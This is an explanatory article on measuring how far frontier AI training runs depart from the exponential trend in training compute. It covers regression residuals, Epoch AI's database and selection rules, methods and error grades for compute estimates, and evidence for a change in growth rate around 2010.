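# How far frontier AI training runs depart from the exponential trend in compute

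## Training compute, trend lines and residuals

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. It has grown roughly exponentially in leading models since about 2010. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of training compute figures, analyzed models released up to May 2024 and estimated that compute grew by a factor of four to five a year. It recommended that range as a baseline for expectations about future models.

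A growth rate describes a trend line, but individual models land above and below it, and their distance from the line can't be determined from the growth rate alone. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the expected distance of the next large model from the line could still be a factor of 1.5 or a factor of 50. To estimate it, we need to define distance from the line and decide which kind of variation matters.

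### What the figures count

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers usually store non-whole numbers). FLOP measures an amount of computation, while chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP per second for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Many chips multiply and add in a single step, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, counts as two FLOP.

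Published compute figures leave out some of the compute a developer uses to produce a model. Developers often train a model several times to find good settings, and papers often omit those trials. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) therefore records only the final training run. Epoch's database likewise counts pretraining, the long first phase of learning from bulk data, and lists later finetuning in a separate column. If a developer discloses no total, Epoch estimates one from the hardware and training time or from the model's design and data.

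The trend covers only final training runs, so it omits a large part of R&D compute spending. Epoch AI's publication index, *Our latest work*, lists a March 2026 newsletter titled "Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending". A company could double its spending on experiments without changing where its models fall relative to the trend.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Epoch AI has published a list of notable models released since 2010. Models qualify through citations, state-of-the-art results, historical importance or wide use. The list begins with a small vision network from the University of Montreal that took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is near the end of the list and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On a chart with a linear scale and Grok 4 at the top, nearly every earlier model would be too close to zero to tell apart.

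On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances apart. One unit on a base-10 scale is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude (OOM). The Montreal network and Grok 4 are about 12.2 OOM apart in training compute. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line on this scale, so analysts can fit exponential growth with ordinary linear regression.

The slope of that line is commonly given as a yearly growth factor, in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or as a doubling time. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the slope is log₁₀ g OOM a year, and the doubling time in years is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, divided by that slope. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier models (the ten largest by training compute at the time of release) grew 4.2x a year after about 2018. That is log₁₀ 4.2, or 0.62, OOM a year, which means compute doubled every 0.48 years,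 just under six months.

Orders of magnitude (OOM) are easier to work with over several years than growth factors because they can be added instead of multiplied, but they also make differences look small. Over five years, a slope of 0.6 OOM a year gives a 1,000-fold increase (3 OOM), while a slope of 0.7 gives an increase of about 3,200-fold (3.5 OOM).

### The regression and the residual

The standard model of the trend is

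log₁₀ C = a + bt + e

where C is a model's training compute in FLOP, t is its release date in years from some starting date, a is the height of the line at that starting date and b is the slope in OOM a year. The last term, e, is the residual: the gap between the model's log compute and the line at its release date. Least-squares regression chooses a and b to make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.

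Suppose a fitted line starts at a = 23.0 at the beginning of 2020 and rises by b = 0.62 a year. A hypothetical model is released in mid-2024, so t = 4.5 and the line is at 23.0 + 0.62 × 4.5 = 25.79, or about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, whose logarithm is 26.30, so the residual is 26.30 − 25.79 = 0.51 OOM. Training therefore used 10^0.51, or about 3.2, times the compute on the line. Dividing the residual by the slope gives 0.51 / 0.62 = 0.82 years, so the line reaches the model's training compute about ten months after its release.

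The number of years a residual represents depends on the slope of the trend. Sevilla and colleagues found a slope of only about 0.2 OOM a year before 2010. At that rate, the same 0.51 OOM would put a model two and a half years ahead of trend, although its compute would still be 3.2 times the trend value.

Epoch AI fitted this equation to 428 notable models released since 2010 and obtained growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3x to 5.2x. (The headline on the same page gives 4.4x.) The interval describes uncertainty about the slope, not how close models stay to the line. Several hundred models can determine a slope fairly precisely even when most of them lie far from the line. For instance, Epoch's entries for March 2023 include OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and DiT-XL/2, an academic image generator, at 6.0 × 10^20. Both count as notable,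 although they are about 4.5 OOM apart.

In one check, the largest models stayed much closer to the trend. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and projected growth of 4x and 5x a year to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. For GPT-4, the projections were 1 × 10^25 FLOP at 4x and 3 × 10^25 at 5x, compared with an estimated 2 × 10^25. For Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, they were 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, compared with an estimated 5 × 10^25. All four projections are within a factor of two (0.3 OOM) of the estimates.

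Two models are weak evidence, and Epoch chose the growth rates after seeing the data. When it used only data from before GPT-3, the candidate rates ranged from about 3x to 7x a year, and the projection was much less precise. The projection also starts from GPT-3 instead of a fitted line, so it carries forward GPT-3's residual. This is appropriate only if departures from the trend persist, as they do in a random walk, instead of fading.

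### Scatter and year-to-year volatility

The contrast between March 2023 and the GPT-3 extrapolation involves both scatter and year-to-year volatility. Scatter is the standard deviation of the residuals across models, in orders of magnitude (OOM). Year-to-year volatility, written K, describes a single series, such as the largest training run in each year. It is the standard deviation of the annual changes in the series' natural logarithm, after subtracting the average change.

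A small invented data set shows how much the two can differ. Fields A and B each produce three models a year for five years. The entries are base-10 logarithms of training compute.

| Year | Field A: largest | Field A: other two | Field B: largest | Field B: other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 23.0, 22.0 | 24.0 | 23.9, 23.8 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 23.6, 22.6 | 25.0 | 24.9, 24.8 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 24.2, 23.2 | 25.2 | 25.1, 25.0 |
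| 4 | 25.8 | 24.8, 23.8 | 26.2 | 26.1, 26.0 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 25.4, 24.4 | 26.4 | 26.3, 26.2 |

In both fields, a regression through all fifteen models gives a slope of 0.6 OOM a year, and the largest run goes from 10^24.0 to 10^26.4. In field A, the line passes through the middle model every year, so each year's residuals are +1, 0 and −1 OOM. The scatter is 0.82 OOM, a factor of between six and seven, but the largest run grows by exactly 0.6 OOM every year, and its K is zero.

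Field B has a scatter of only 0.21 OOM because its models stay close together and the group stays near the trend line. But the compute of its largest run grows unevenly, rising tenfold, then by a factor of 1.6, then tenfold, then by 1.6 again. These annual changes are 1.0, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.2 OOM, with a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM. K uses natural logarithms, and one OOM is 2.303 natural-log units, so K is 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.92.

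In field A, a forecast for a typical new model needs a wide range, but a forecast for next year's largest run needs almost none. In field B, a forecaster who knows the trend line can place any model fairly well, but one who adds average growth to this year's largest run will miss by a factor of 2.5 every time. How far the next large model will land from the line therefore depends on whether "large" means one of many big models or the biggest so far. A K from one study and a scatter from another measure different things, even after converting the units.

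### Breaks in the line, and two statistical tools

Residuals depend on the trend line they are measured from, and one straight line may not fit the whole period. A trend has a kink when its slope changes at some date but the line stays connected, and a jump when its level shifts abruptly, with or without a change of slope. Sevilla and colleagues found a kink around 2010, when growth sped up with no visible discontinuity. Fitting a single straight line across a real break produces long runs of residuals with the same sign, which look like departures by individual models but result from fitting the wrong line.

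Adding a break always improves the fit somewhat, so analysts need a rule for deciding whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, equals k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted trend accounts for the data. Lower is better, and the first term penalises each extra parameter. Epoch AI fitted trends to frontier models from 2010 to May 2024, leaving out two unusually compute-heavy Go-playing systems, and obtained a BIC of 222.4 for a straight line, 201.5 for a kink and 203.2 for a jump. These scores are strong evidence for some kind of break, but those for a kink and a jump differ by less than two points.

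The bootstrap puts an interval around a fitted number, such as the slope of a trend line. The analyst draws models at random from the data set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then refits the line and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes forms a 90% interval. In a study of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI did this 500 times and found a median growth rate of 4.17x a year, with 80% of the results between 3.74x and 4.62x. The simple bootstrap treats models as independent draws, which suits a large collection of separate models better than a series of record-setting models, each of which must use more compute than the last.

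### The current growth rate

The 5 November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months). The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold over that period. The edition gives no interval for the growth rate, but Epoch AI's summary of its key findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the same estimate.

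In logarithmic terms, the interval is 0.60 to 0.78 OOM a year. Two forecasts that start from the same point but use opposite ends of the interval will differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five. If residuals of half an OOM, like that of the invented model above, are common among large models, uncertainty about the growth rate is a minor part of the uncertainty in any forecast for next year. Over five years, it can matter more than the residual.

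## Choosing the models and allowing for errors in their compute estimates

Before fitting a trend line, an analyst has to choose which models to include and estimate how much compute each one used. A sample with many small models has larger residuals than a sample of the biggest ones, and an error in a compute estimate looks the same on a chart as a real departure from the trend.

### Epoch's database

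The database began with the 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 that Sevilla and colleagues collected for their 2022 paper. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 for 2010 to 2022 in the earlier paper. *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, puts the total at 3,731 models in late November 2026, up from 3,545 in June. Only 1,429 of them have a training compute figure. Epoch classes 1,128 as notable and 138 as frontier models. The total includes models that Epoch found during other research, such as its work on AI for biology, so the notable subset is the closest match to the original 123.

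Under the notability criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the citation test requires more than 5,000 citations, and wide use means more than a million monthly users. A model also qualifies if its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add other models that they judge equally notable. The 2022 paper and the 2024 analysis used a lower citation threshold of 1,000 and had no cost test, and the database's FAQ still listed 1,000 in November 2026.

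The cost test matters for residuals because it selects models for their compute. A model that was expensive to train counts as notable automatically, while a cheaper one must qualify through its citations, users or results. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch also prefers to list the one that used the most compute. Both rules favor models that used more compute.

Many models are missing from Epoch AI's data. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023, of which 44 had known training compute. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 notable. It tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and models that developers never reveal don't appear at all. Coverage is best for language and vision models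 since 2018, and sparse before 2010.

### Two ways to estimate compute

When a developer reports no total, Epoch usually relies on one of two calculations.

One is to count operations. When a network processes an example, each connection takes about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, and it takes about twice as many operations: one set for the gradients of the weights and another for the gradients that the previous layer needs. Training on one example therefore costs about three forward passes, or six FLOP per connection. For a language model with N parameters that sees D tokens (pieces of text) once during training, this gives

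C ≈ 6ND

Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token. N should include only these active parameters, or the compute estimate will be too high.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large distributed runs at 30% to 50%.

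Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has enough documentation for both methods. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens. The operation count is

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

For the hardware method, Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. Epoch used a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second and assumed 40% utilization:

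1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The estimates differ by 9%, or 0.04 OOM. The hardware estimate would have been 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP if Epoch had assumed 30% utilization, and 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP if it had assumed 50%. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the details. Misreading a source can cause a larger error. Meta also gave a total of 3.3 million chip hours for pretraining, which included other models. Using that total for the 70B model would overestimate its compute by 0.28 OOM.

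Most models have much less documentation. Of the 3,731 records, 558 have a training time and only 63 have a utilization figure of the kind used here. When even the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends using the average peak speed of hardware in papers from the same year. For 2021, the average is 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second with 32-bit numbers and 3.7 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers, so choosing the wrong number format would shift the estimate by a factor of 5.7, or 0.75 OOM. Using a yearly average also makes unusual models look more typical than they are, which hides some of the real scatter.

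When the developer of a closed model discloses neither its design nor the hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would typically produce the closed model's score. It adjusts the result if it knows something about the developer's computing resources. When Epoch compiled a list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, it used this method for models whose developers had not reported the details.

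The weakness of this method is that scores depend on more than compute. If a developer gets unusually good results from a given amount of compute, the method will overestimate how much was used. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch tried to limit the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

### How large the errors are

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their compute estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, based on a few papers for which they could compare different estimation methods. To include this error in their confidence intervals, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between 1/2 and 2, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, each time they resampled the data.

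The range runs from −0.30 to +0.30 OOM. A uniform distribution over this range has a standard deviation of 0.60/√12 ≈ 0.17 OOM, or a factor of 1.5. The standard deviation for the whole database is probably larger, since methods can be compared only on well-documented models.

Epoch AI now gives each record a confidence grade. Its *Changelog* notes that the grades have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. The table converts these intervals to orders of magnitude. The last column is an additional calculation of the standard deviation, which divides half the interval's width by 1.645 and assumes that errors in log compute follow a normal distribution.

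| Grade | Typical basis | 90% interval | In OOM | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported directly, or calculated with little guesswork | Factor of 3 either way | ±0.48 | 0.29 OOM |
| Likely | Some important details are ambiguous | Factor of 10 | ±1.0 | 0.61 OOM |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | Factor of 31 | ±1.5 | 0.91 OOM |

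The record for MedBERT, a medical language model, for example, falls below the top grade because its developers reported a week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix hardware. Those two details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The implied standard deviations are better treated as rough upper limits than as measured errors. The "Confident" grade includes figures that came straight from developers and may have almost no error. Each grade also describes the most uncertain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size). That is usually compute, but when it isn't, the grade overstates the error in compute.

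Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate because the figure depends on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. Taken literally, the grade implies a 90% interval from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP around the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. The low end is below the estimate for Llama 2-70B and the high end is above the one for Grok 4. The real uncertainty may well be narrower, but the grade still weakens the earlier check against GPT-3's growth path, because the GPT-4 estimate could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

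The share of measured scatter that comes from estimation error will depend on the mix of grades in a sample. The errors could be small for academic models with published details and large for recent closed models, which forecasters care about most.

### What a compute figure includes

The figures cover only final training runs, and developers can spend much more on compute for the rest of their research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, over periods that ended in 2025.

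If this share were the same everywhere, leaving out the other research would lower every point on the chart by the same distance and wouldn't change the scatter. But the shares for OpenAI and MiniMax differ by a factor of 2.4, or 0.37 OOM. Two models with equal residuals could come from research programs of quite different sizes. (The comparison is in dollars. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP could be smaller or larger.)

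Epoch AI left the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its frontier fit. Most of the training compute counted for these systems went into simulated games that generated their training data. Language model developers also generate training data with computers, but Denain and Wu treat synthetic data generation as research spending outside the final training run. The Go systems' figures therefore include a kind of compute that a language model's figure can leave out. When Epoch included both systems, its estimate of recent frontier growth fell from 4.2x a year to 3.3x.

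For models from 2025 and 2026, the main question is how to count reinforcement learning after pretraining. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 start as ordinary language models and then go through a second stage of training, which Epoch AI describes as feedback on their solutions to difficult problems. Epoch's definitions aren't fully consistent about such later stages. Its field guide defines training compute as pretraining plus finetuning, whereas its estimation guide assigns finetuning to a separate column. Denain and Wu include all post-training in the final run. Comparing recent models therefore requires reading the notes on individual records to see which stages each figure covers.

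In 2025 the difference was usually small. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an Epoch AI analysis in which reasoning stages typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, while the whole training run for xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10^26. Leaving out a stage of that size would lower Grok 3's total by 1% at most. But developers could expand such a stage a hundredfold, making it as large as the rest of the run, and leaving it out would then lower the model's residual by 0.30 OOM. Epoch AI has called the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, so it is hard to tell from public information how far developers have expanded these stages.

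Compute for reinforcement learning is difficult to estimate even when developers disclose a lot. Nvidia used about 140,000 hours on H100 chips for the reasoning stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, which The Decoder gives as roughly 10^23 FLOP. That implies utilization of about 20%, meaning that the chips averaged about 20% of their peak speed. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, Nvidia's chip hours would amount to only 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

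### How selection changes the scatter

Sevilla and colleagues removed models with exceptionally low compute before they fitted their trends. For each model, they calculated how far its log compute was from the average for other models released within 18 months before or after it, and divided the difference by the standard deviation. They excluded models with a Z-score below −2, a threshold they chose so that it would automatically select the outliers they had first picked out by eye. According to the paper's text, this removed five of the 123 systems, although one of its charts marks seven. Many of the outliers came from relatively new areas of research, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek.

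If log compute followed a normal distribution, only about three of 123 models would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. Removing them would reduce the standard deviation by about 6%, so a scatter of 1.5 OOM would become 1.41. Five or seven exclusions suggest a longer tail of small models and a larger reduction. Sevilla and colleagues kept models with very high compute by default because they wanted to study them, so the exclusions also raise the average. Anyone measuring scatter should report it with and without the low outliers.

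The search for models can also affect scatter. Sevilla and colleagues noted that little-cited papers from recent years are easier to find than those from several decades ago, so a larger database would gain many recent low-budget experiments and few old ones. Epoch's coverage fits this pattern. In June 2026, its database had 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 2,337 from 2018 onward. The field also grew over that time, so search effort doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, if scatter appears to increase over the years, one possible reason is that Epoch found more of the recent small models.

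The notability tests keep many of the small models out of the usual trend fits, but they work differently for different periods. Unlike a paper from 2015, a model from last year probably hasn't had time to collect 5,000 citations, so it is more likely to qualify through a benchmark result, its number of users or its cost. Sevilla and colleagues had a similar problem with models from 2020 onward, so they selected those models subjectively.

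Missing estimates for closed models could bias the scatter in either direction. If the missing models are large, the sample lacks points at the top of the range. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed large models as one possible reason growth among the biggest models seemed slow between 2016 and 2022. Epoch has since argued that the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known, while smaller ones may not be. But the public can know that a model exists without knowing its compute. In 2023, more than a third of notable base models had no compute estimate, and a regression leaves them out.

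Estimated growth rates have been fairly robust to these issues. For notable models, the estimate was 4.4x a year in the 2022 paper and 4.1x in the 2024 analysis, which included more than three times as many models. There is less reason to expect the scatter around the trend to be as stable, because adding small models evenly across all years would increase the residuals without changing the slope.

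### Three samples

The broadest sample, all notable models with compute estimates, is the best choice for questions about the field as a whole, such as how fast the training compute of a typical notable model is growing or how much compute varies among these models. It is a poor guide to the next very large model because much of its scatter comes from combining image generators, game-playing systems and leading language models.

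The running top ten is better suited to large models. It includes every model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at its release, even if bigger ones later overtook it. Epoch AI adopted this definition of frontier models in 2024, replacing one based on distance above the average, partly because the new definition is less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models. When Epoch varied the cutoff from the top five to the top 20, estimated compute growth from 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year.

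Before taking the top ten models for a later study, Epoch AI removed those that developers had finetuned from an existing base model. If it had taken the top ten first, several versions of one large model could have filled the list and pushed out separate training runs, assuming finetuned versions inherited the compute of their base model.

The top ten has less scatter partly because of how it is defined. A model can't enter with less compute than the tenth-largest model at the time, so it can't fall far below the others. The July 2026 version of Epoch AI's database page defined frontier models as the top ten, but by November Epoch AI was using the top five. Given the results for different cutoffs, this probably won't change the growth rate much. It might change the scatter, since the minimum for entry is now higher, and a comparison between the old and new frontier samples would need to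 allow for the change in cutoff.

Record-setting models are the narrowest sample and the right one for tracking the largest training run over time. Sevilla and colleagues found only 26 such models between 1952 and 2022, even after excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They cautioned against fitting trends to records, which outliers are likely to dominate.

The two AlphaGo systems are an example. They used so much compute that several later models, which would otherwise have set records, fell short. Excluding the two systems raised the number of record-setting models between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine, and raised R² (the share of variation that the line explains) from 0.66 to 0.93. Removing two points from a regression on all notable models would have little effect, but here it changed which other models were in the sample.

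Errors in compute estimates affect which models count as records. If Epoch AI overestimates a model's compute, that model is more likely to appear as a record and to keep the next real record out of the series. If Epoch underestimates it, the model may never enter the series. Estimates for apparent records will therefore tend to be too high, and the errors could be large for the closed models whose estimates are graded "Speculative". Missing estimates can also make the series look flat. In July 2026, for example, the largest run known to Epoch was still Grok 4, from a year earlier.

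## Deciding whether growth changed around 2010

After choosing a sample, an analyst must decide how far back a single trend line can run. The published estimates all show training compute growing much faster in the 2010s than in earlier decades. The data provide much weaker evidence about when growth sped up and whether the change was abrupt.

### The first estimates

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute behind 15 systems in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post also known as *AI and Compute*. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it. They found that compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017. This is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in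 training for headline AI results* (2018) reports that the post originally gave 3.5 months. It also quotes the post's comparison with Moore's law, in which doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

A growth rate estimated from so few systems depends heavily on the last ones. Epoch AI's list of notable models gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, while a 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10^23. Epoch doesn't explain the lower figure in its changelog. With Epoch's numbers, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. But Epoch has a higher figure for GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, than for AlphaGo Zero, and the doubling time from AlexNet to GNMT is 3.5 months.

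The estimated doubling time also depends on the period studied. Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models released between AlexNet and December 2017, close to OpenAI's result. When they extended the period to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. They preferred to attribute the difference to a separate trend among the largest models, but a short period of unusually fast growth would also produce it.

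In a 2019 addendum to the OpenAI post, Girish Sastry and colleagues added ten older papers and extended the series back to 1959. Compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The estimates for the older systems were meant to be correct only to the order of magnitude, while those for the later systems were meant to be correct within a factor of two or three.

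The addendum also found that booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on the compute trend. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the old growth rate, even a complete five-year halt would have left compute about 0.8 OOM below trend, which is within the error of a single estimate.

### Whether the slope changed

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines to the periods before and after the supposed change, and tried both 2010 and 2012 as the dividing year. The fits below exclude only the low-compute outliers.

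| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 | 0.77 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 | 0.70 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 | 0.83 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 | 0.58 |

A doubling time of 21.3 months is a slope of 0.170 OOM a year, and 5.6 months is 0.645. If the old line had continued for ten years after 2010, it would have fallen short of the new one by

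10 × (0.645 − 0.170) = 4.75 OOM,

a factor of about 56,000. Even with the fastest old rate and the slowest new rate in the intervals, the shortfall is 3.6 OOM, or a factor of 4,000. Errors of a factor of two in the recent estimates, or ten in the early ones, can't account for a gap that large.

Individual models show the same thing. The old line reaches about 2 × 10^14 FLOP at the end of 2009 and would have reached 3 × 10^16 by November 2022. The smallest 2022 model in Epoch AI's list, DeepMind's language model Mogrifier RLSTM, used 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, more than four times the old line's value. GPT-3.5, from the same month, is nearly eight OOM above the line. Selection could explain why some listed models are above the line, but it would be strange for it to exclude every notable model below it.

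The change also has a plausible cause. In its study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI estimated that chip speed rose 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of training runs 1.53x. Faster chips alone would double compute about every two years, close to the rate before 2010. The rest of the growth came from developers training on more chips for longer.

### When it changed

The early data are too sparse and too scattered to date the change precisely. There are only 19 models over 58 years, about one every three years, and models from the same year can differ greatly in training compute. In Epoch AI's database, a version of the perceptron (an early neural network) from March 1960 took 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP to train. ADALINE, a small network from three months later, took 6.6 × 10^3. The difference is 5 OOM, or about 30 years of growth at the old rate. The early fit has a high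 R² mainly because the line rises by almost ten OOM over the period, so R² can be high even when the residuals are large.

More data from around 2010 would help, but a change in slope is hard to detect at first. After two years, the compute levels implied by the old and new growth rates differ by less than one OOM. The ten models from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's list range from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, a spread of 2.2 OOM. Those models could belong to either trend, which is why moving the dividing year from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the slopes in the table.

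Sevilla and colleagues therefore chose a date based on the field's history. Some earlier systems shared some or all of the features of AlexNet, the network with which many accounts start the deep learning era. AlexNet was large, ran on graphics processors (GPUs) and beat older methods by a wide margin. Researchers had described the value of GPUs for large-scale training by 2005 and had trained convolutional networks (the type AlexNet used) on them by 2006. By 2010, a handwriting recognition network with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, had substantially improved on the best previous results.

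Speech recognition also began turning to deep networks before AlexNet. At a 2009 workshop, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton argued that the field would need them to overcome some of its problems, and by early 2012 this was the dominant view among leading speech groups. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that 2010 best fits the evidence as the start of the deep learning era, though they considered the date open to reasonable debate. Their summary of the paper gives a range of 2010 to 2012.

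Part of the disagreement is about when GPU use became common. Sevilla and colleagues thought researchers commonly used GPUs for large models by 2010, whereas OpenAI called their use in machine learning uncommon before 2012. Both could be right if a few groups adopted GPUs early and most followed later. In that case, the average growth rate may not have changed when the first deep learning systems appeared.

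A statistical alternative is to let the data choose the date. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, uses a method called a Chow scan on a different AI trend. For each possible break date, the analyst fits separate lines before and after it and calculates

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)],

where S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around a single line, S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines and n is the number of models. The estimated break is the date with the largest F. Because the analyst has searched for the largest value, the usual significance thresholds for F are too lenient, so *TasteVal* uses a bootstrap to test the result.

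Uncertainty about the date of a break also adds uncertainty to the estimated growth rate. When *TasteVal* chose the date again in each bootstrap sample, its 95% interval for the doubling time after the break was 1.7 to 5.0 months. With the date fixed, the interval narrowed to 2.3 to 4.8 months. Sevilla and colleagues fixed the dividing year in each fit, so their intervals leave out this source of uncertainty. The omission probably matters little for the growth rate after 2010, because dividing the data at 2010 or 2012 gives similar results. A scan of the long series could still show how wide the range of plausible dates is.

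### Whether the change was abrupt

Although Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump around 2010, the lines they fitted separately to the earlier and later periods don't meet. If the periods are divided at 2010, the early line ends at 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the later one starts at 10^15, a gap of 0.7 OOM. If they are divided at 2012, the early line ends at 3 × 10^15 FLOP and the later one starts at 10^17, a gap of 1.5 OOM. Some of each gap is ordinary growth between the last model before the divide and the first one after it. If those two models were a year apart, growth at the faster rate would account for about 0.6 OOM.

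The rest could easily be noise. If models were evenly spaced within each period, the R² values would imply residuals with a standard deviation of about 1.5 OOM. The gaps are measured at the ends of the regression lines, where the lines are least certain, and would have standard errors of roughly 0.8 OOM for 2010 and 0.65 OOM for 2012. The 2010 gap is therefore consistent with no jump. The 2012 gap is more suggestive of one, but it shrinks to about 0.9 OOM after allowing for a year's growth.

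Growth may instead have sped up smoothly, without a break. Epoch AI raised this possibility in 2024, after noting the difference in growth rates before and after 2010, but left it for future work. Its published tests cover only 2010 to May 2024. They include hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. For notable models, the hyperbolic fit had a BIC of 1354.5, slightly worse than 1351.9 for a straight line, and it was the best fit in 24% of bootstrap samples. For frontier models without the two AlphaGo outliers, its BIC was 261.6, against 222.4 for a straight line, and it was never the best fit. These results count against hyperbolic growth after 2010, but they can't show how growth changed around 2010 because they leave out earlier models. No later test that includes those models appears to have been published.

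Rough arithmetic rules out the simplest smooth curves. Suppose the growth rate rose by the same amount every year, passing through 0.170 OOM a year in 1981 and 0.645 in 2016, the midpoints of the two periods. It would have risen by about 0.0136 a year and been negative before 1968. Compute would then have shrunk in the first years of the series, and there is no sign that it did.

A hyperbolic curve through the same two rates avoids negative growth but reaches infinity around 2028. It also implies growth of nearly 40x a year between February 2022 and May 2024. Epoch AI estimated 4.4x a year for notable models over that period, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

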